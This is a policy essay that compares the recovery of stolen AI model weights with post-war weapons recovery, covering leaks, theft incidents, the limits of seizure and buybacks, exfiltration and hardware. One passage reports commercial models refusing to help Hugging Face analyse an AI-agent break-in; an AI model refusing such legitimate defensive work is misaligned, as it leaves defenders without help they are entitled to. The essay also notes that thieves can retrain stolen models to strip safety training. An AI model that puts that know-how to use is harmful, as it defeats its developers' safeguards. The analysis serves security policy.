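The best-known leak of weights happened in 2023. Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February, and within about a week someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating, and programmers soon had the smallest model running on laptops. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak did little visible harm, probably because the models were weak by later standards. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online, and the company's chief executive said a customer's employee had leaked it.

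In both cases the weights had already gone to outsiders with permission to use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have become public since. A state that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that nobody has stolen any.

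Several incidents in 2026 came close to exposing model weights but did not. In March Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, according to Fortune (2026). In April contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) probably describes the same episode, which it attributes to users guessing where the model was. The group could use the model but did not get its weights. Anthropic has also accused Chinese firms of extracting Claude's capabilities through networks of accounts, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). That method copies some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

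Even a claimed theft can be hard to assess. In 2026 an anonymous account, burner22, posted what it said was part of a stolen Anthropic model. The account listed one of the 772 files the full model would need. As evidence, it said that the model's codename had appeared in the Claude Code leak and that the numbers in the files were consistent with one another. A hoaxer could have copied the codename from the leak and made up consistent numbers, and nobody appears to have confirmed the claim.

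### How far ahead a stolen model would be

Many developers publish their weights, so the value of a stolen model depends partly on how much better it is than these open models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in cyber skills was larger, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be more reliable, because developers cannot train on questions they have not seen.

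A thief who took today's best released model would therefore be between four and ten months ahead of what anyone can download. The lead would be longer for an unreleased model.

### Why seizure does not work

Each rifle that Albanian police seize leaves one fewer in circulation, but seizing a computer with stolen weights on it doesn't stop anyone else with a copy from using the model or making more copies. Removing the model from circulation requires finding every copy, which becomes very unlikely as the number of holders grows. The table is based on the assumptions that investigators have the same chance of finding each holder's copy and that finding one does not help them find another.

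| Separate holders | Chance of finding every copy if each search succeeds 90% of the time | If each search succeeds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

Recovering 90 per cent of looted rifles would have more than doubled Albania's recovery rate. The same rate would be less useful against stolen model weights, because anyone who still had a copy could make more. If fifty people held the model, about five would still have it, and any of them could supply the other forty-five again.

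Seizure could still work in the first hours if investigators reached the thief before he passed the files on. Arrests may also deter other thieves. But a state that had stolen weights would keep them on its own servers, where foreign police could not seize them.

### Buybacks, amnesties and community rewards

The Iraqi trader who sold missiles to the Americans no longer had them afterwards, but someone who sells stolen weights can keep a copy. The buyer has only the seller's promise to delete it. Ransomware gangs also take payment to delete stolen files, and they sometimes break that promise. When British police and their partners broke into the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found data from victims who had already paid.

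A buyback of weights would therefore have the usual risks of cash purchases, such as encouraging more theft, without their main benefit. Paying for information makes more sense, because learning how the thief got in, or who else has the files, is useful even if the informant keeps a copy.

An amnesty has the same problem, because nobody can prove that he has no other copy. Albania's police could not verify that a man had handed in all his rifles either, but each rifle he handed in left him with one fewer to use. Deleting a copy of a model gives up nothing if the holder keeps another. An amnesty might still persuade a frightened employee to admit a theft before the files spread, but it would have to come much faster than Albania's first one did.

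The UN offered Albanian villages public works, such as roads, in return for guns. This depended on people knowing which of their neighbours had guns and pressing them to hand the weapons in. Neighbours are unlikely to know who has a file on a hard drive. Members of a group that shares stolen weights online may know each other only by false names, and they would have no use for a shared reward such as a road.

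Search teams could disable Libya's missiles where they found them, but a developer cannot disable a copy of its weights on someone else's computer. It could try to make stolen files useless by encrypting them in advance and keeping the keys in separate hardware, much as a missile needs a separate gripstock to fire. This protects stored files better than a running model, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a study of how attackers could get weights out of a data centre, assumes that the attacker already controls such a server.

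### No total, and no rust

A recovery rate would mean very little for stolen weights, because anyone who has them can make more copies. Albania's rate made sense because looters had taken a fixed number of weapons, even if nobody knew exactly how many. If ten people have copies of a stolen model and investigators delete nine, the recovery rate is 90 per cent. If the remaining holder then sends the model to ninety others, the rate falls to 9 per cent, because nine of 100 copies have been deleted, even though nothing more has been stolen from the laboratory. It would be more useful to ask whether anyone likely to misuse the model has a working copy.

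The threat from stolen weights also declines less over time than the threat from Libya's missiles did. A copied file works as well as the original, and its holder can test it by running it.

A stolen model can even become more dangerous with age. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) argues that a leak of a model with dangerous capabilities would be safe only if its safety training could withstand every future method of removing it. No developer can promise this, and a holder who fails to remove the safeguards this year can try again next year with better tools.

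### How custody fails

Albania's depots were looted mainly because their guards had left, and the known lapses at AI companies also had ordinary causes, such as a packaging mistake and a flaw in a contractor's platform. None of these failures required anyone to defeat the strongest defences. A laboratory can protect its main servers well and still lose its weights through a partner with looser rules or an employee with legitimate access.

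Insiders are a particular worry. In October 2026 American authorities arrested an OpenAI employee and charged him with trying to intercept conversations with a hidden recorder (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). The charge, which a court has yet to test, concerns conversations rather than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its 2024 report, describes this kind of leak as harder to prevent than the theft of weights. A laboratory can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is also in documents, conversations and people's heads.

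Anthropic cut the number of accounts with access to weights, much as Albania reduced what it had to guard by disposing of its surplus ammunition. A laboratory could also delete old models it no longer needs and stop partners from keeping copies. This would probably cost less than guarding every copy to the highest standard, but customers who want models served from many data centres will create pressure to keep more copies.

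Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and attackers have better AI to help them. It also argues that blocking other ways of exploiting its models, such as collecting their answers in bulk, makes stealing the weights more attractive.

### The first hours

The search of Libya's bunkers produced most of its results in the first few months. The useful period for a search is shorter when weights are stolen. By the day after the Claude Code leak, users had reportedly made about a thousand copies of the code on GitHub.

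Weights are much bulkier than source code, which gives defenders some time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* notes that a thief has to move far more data than someone stealing customer records, and that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, was released in July 2026 and has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI. At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes. If limits on outbound traffic held a thief to 100 gigabytes a day, stealing a model of that size would take 28 days, and the laboratory could stop the theft at any point during that time.

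That time is useful only if somebody notices. Anthropic ended the contractors' access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it, but they had already had access for about two weeks, so faster detection would have helped far more than a faster response.

### What the thief wants

A model thief's motives would matter as much as those of Libya's commanders, who mostly kept their missiles instead of passing them on. A state that stole weights to gain an advantage would lose that advantage by sharing them, so it might use the model against its enemies for years without letting anyone else have it. A criminal might sell several copies, and an activist who believed that AI should be free might publish the weights.

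Governments would have the most influence over people and companies with something to lose. An ordinary business has little reason to risk a lawsuit by using a stolen model when it can legally download one that is a few months behind. Hosting companies can remove copies from their sites. As the LLaMA leak showed, this does not make the files disappear, but it can make them less convenient to get. Removing copies would do little about thieves who, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, do not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

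### Hardware and newer models

The danger from stolen weights is easy to exaggerate, as it was for Libya's missiles. Many looters had missile tubes but not the gripstocks needed to fire them. Someone who steals a large model likewise needs specialised chips to run it and people who know how to set it up. Just holding a 2.8-terabyte model in memory would take 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which would put it beyond most hobbyists.

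But chips are easier to get than gripstocks were, because companies rent them out. At $3 an hour each, 35 chips would cost about $2,500 a day, which a successful criminal gang could afford, and a compressed version of the model would need fewer. A state would have its own chips. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for large operations. A thief who wanted to run a thousand copies at once to attack many targets would need up to 35,000 chips, and a rental company might notice a customer renting that many.

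Chips resemble rifles more than weights do, because they are physical objects that a government can count and seize, and each one can do only so much work at a time. If police shut down the only servers on which a gang can run a stolen model, they stop the gang from using it, even though the files survive elsewhere. This is the best reason to think some kind of recovery might work after a theft, but seizing chips would fail against a state or anyone who could quickly rent more.

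Newer models would also overtake the stolen one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, matching a stolen model two years later would take an eighth of the original computing power. With open models less than a year behind, the thief's advantage over everyone else would not last long.

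An outdated weapon can still do harm, however. Albanian criminals still use old Kalashnikovs, although modern pistols are available. A stolen model that could break into hospitals' computers on the day of the theft could still do so two years later at any hospital that had not fixed the same flaws. Defences would improve over those two years if defenders used the time.

Defenders can also benefit from weights outside the developers' control. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in to its systems by an AI agent. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), commercial models refused to analyse the attack because the material looked like offensive hacking, so the company used an open model on its own machines. This is a reasonable argument for publishing some models, but it does little to excuse theft, because defenders can use models that developers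 have chosen to publish. The paper also notes that the incident does not show that releasing weights would have prevented the break-in.

The counter-argument is strongest for a model that is only slightly better than open models, since stealing it would add little to what criminals can already get. It is much weaker for a model with a new and dangerous ability, because a six-month lead could give criminals time to do serious damage before most organisations had repaired their systems.

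### Protecting the targets

The part of the Libyan programme that applies best to stolen model weights may be the help American experts gave neighbouring countries in protecting aircraft from unrecovered missiles, because this kind of work does not require knowing how many weapons are missing or who has them.

Anthropic did something similar before any known theft. When tests showed that its Mythos models were much better at offensive hacking than earlier models, it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access so that they can secure important software. A developer that discovered a theft could also tell the owners of likely targets what the stolen model can do, and use its own copy to find their weaknesses before the thieves do. But it would have to admit the theft quickly, and a company worried about its reputation might prefer to wait until it was certain.
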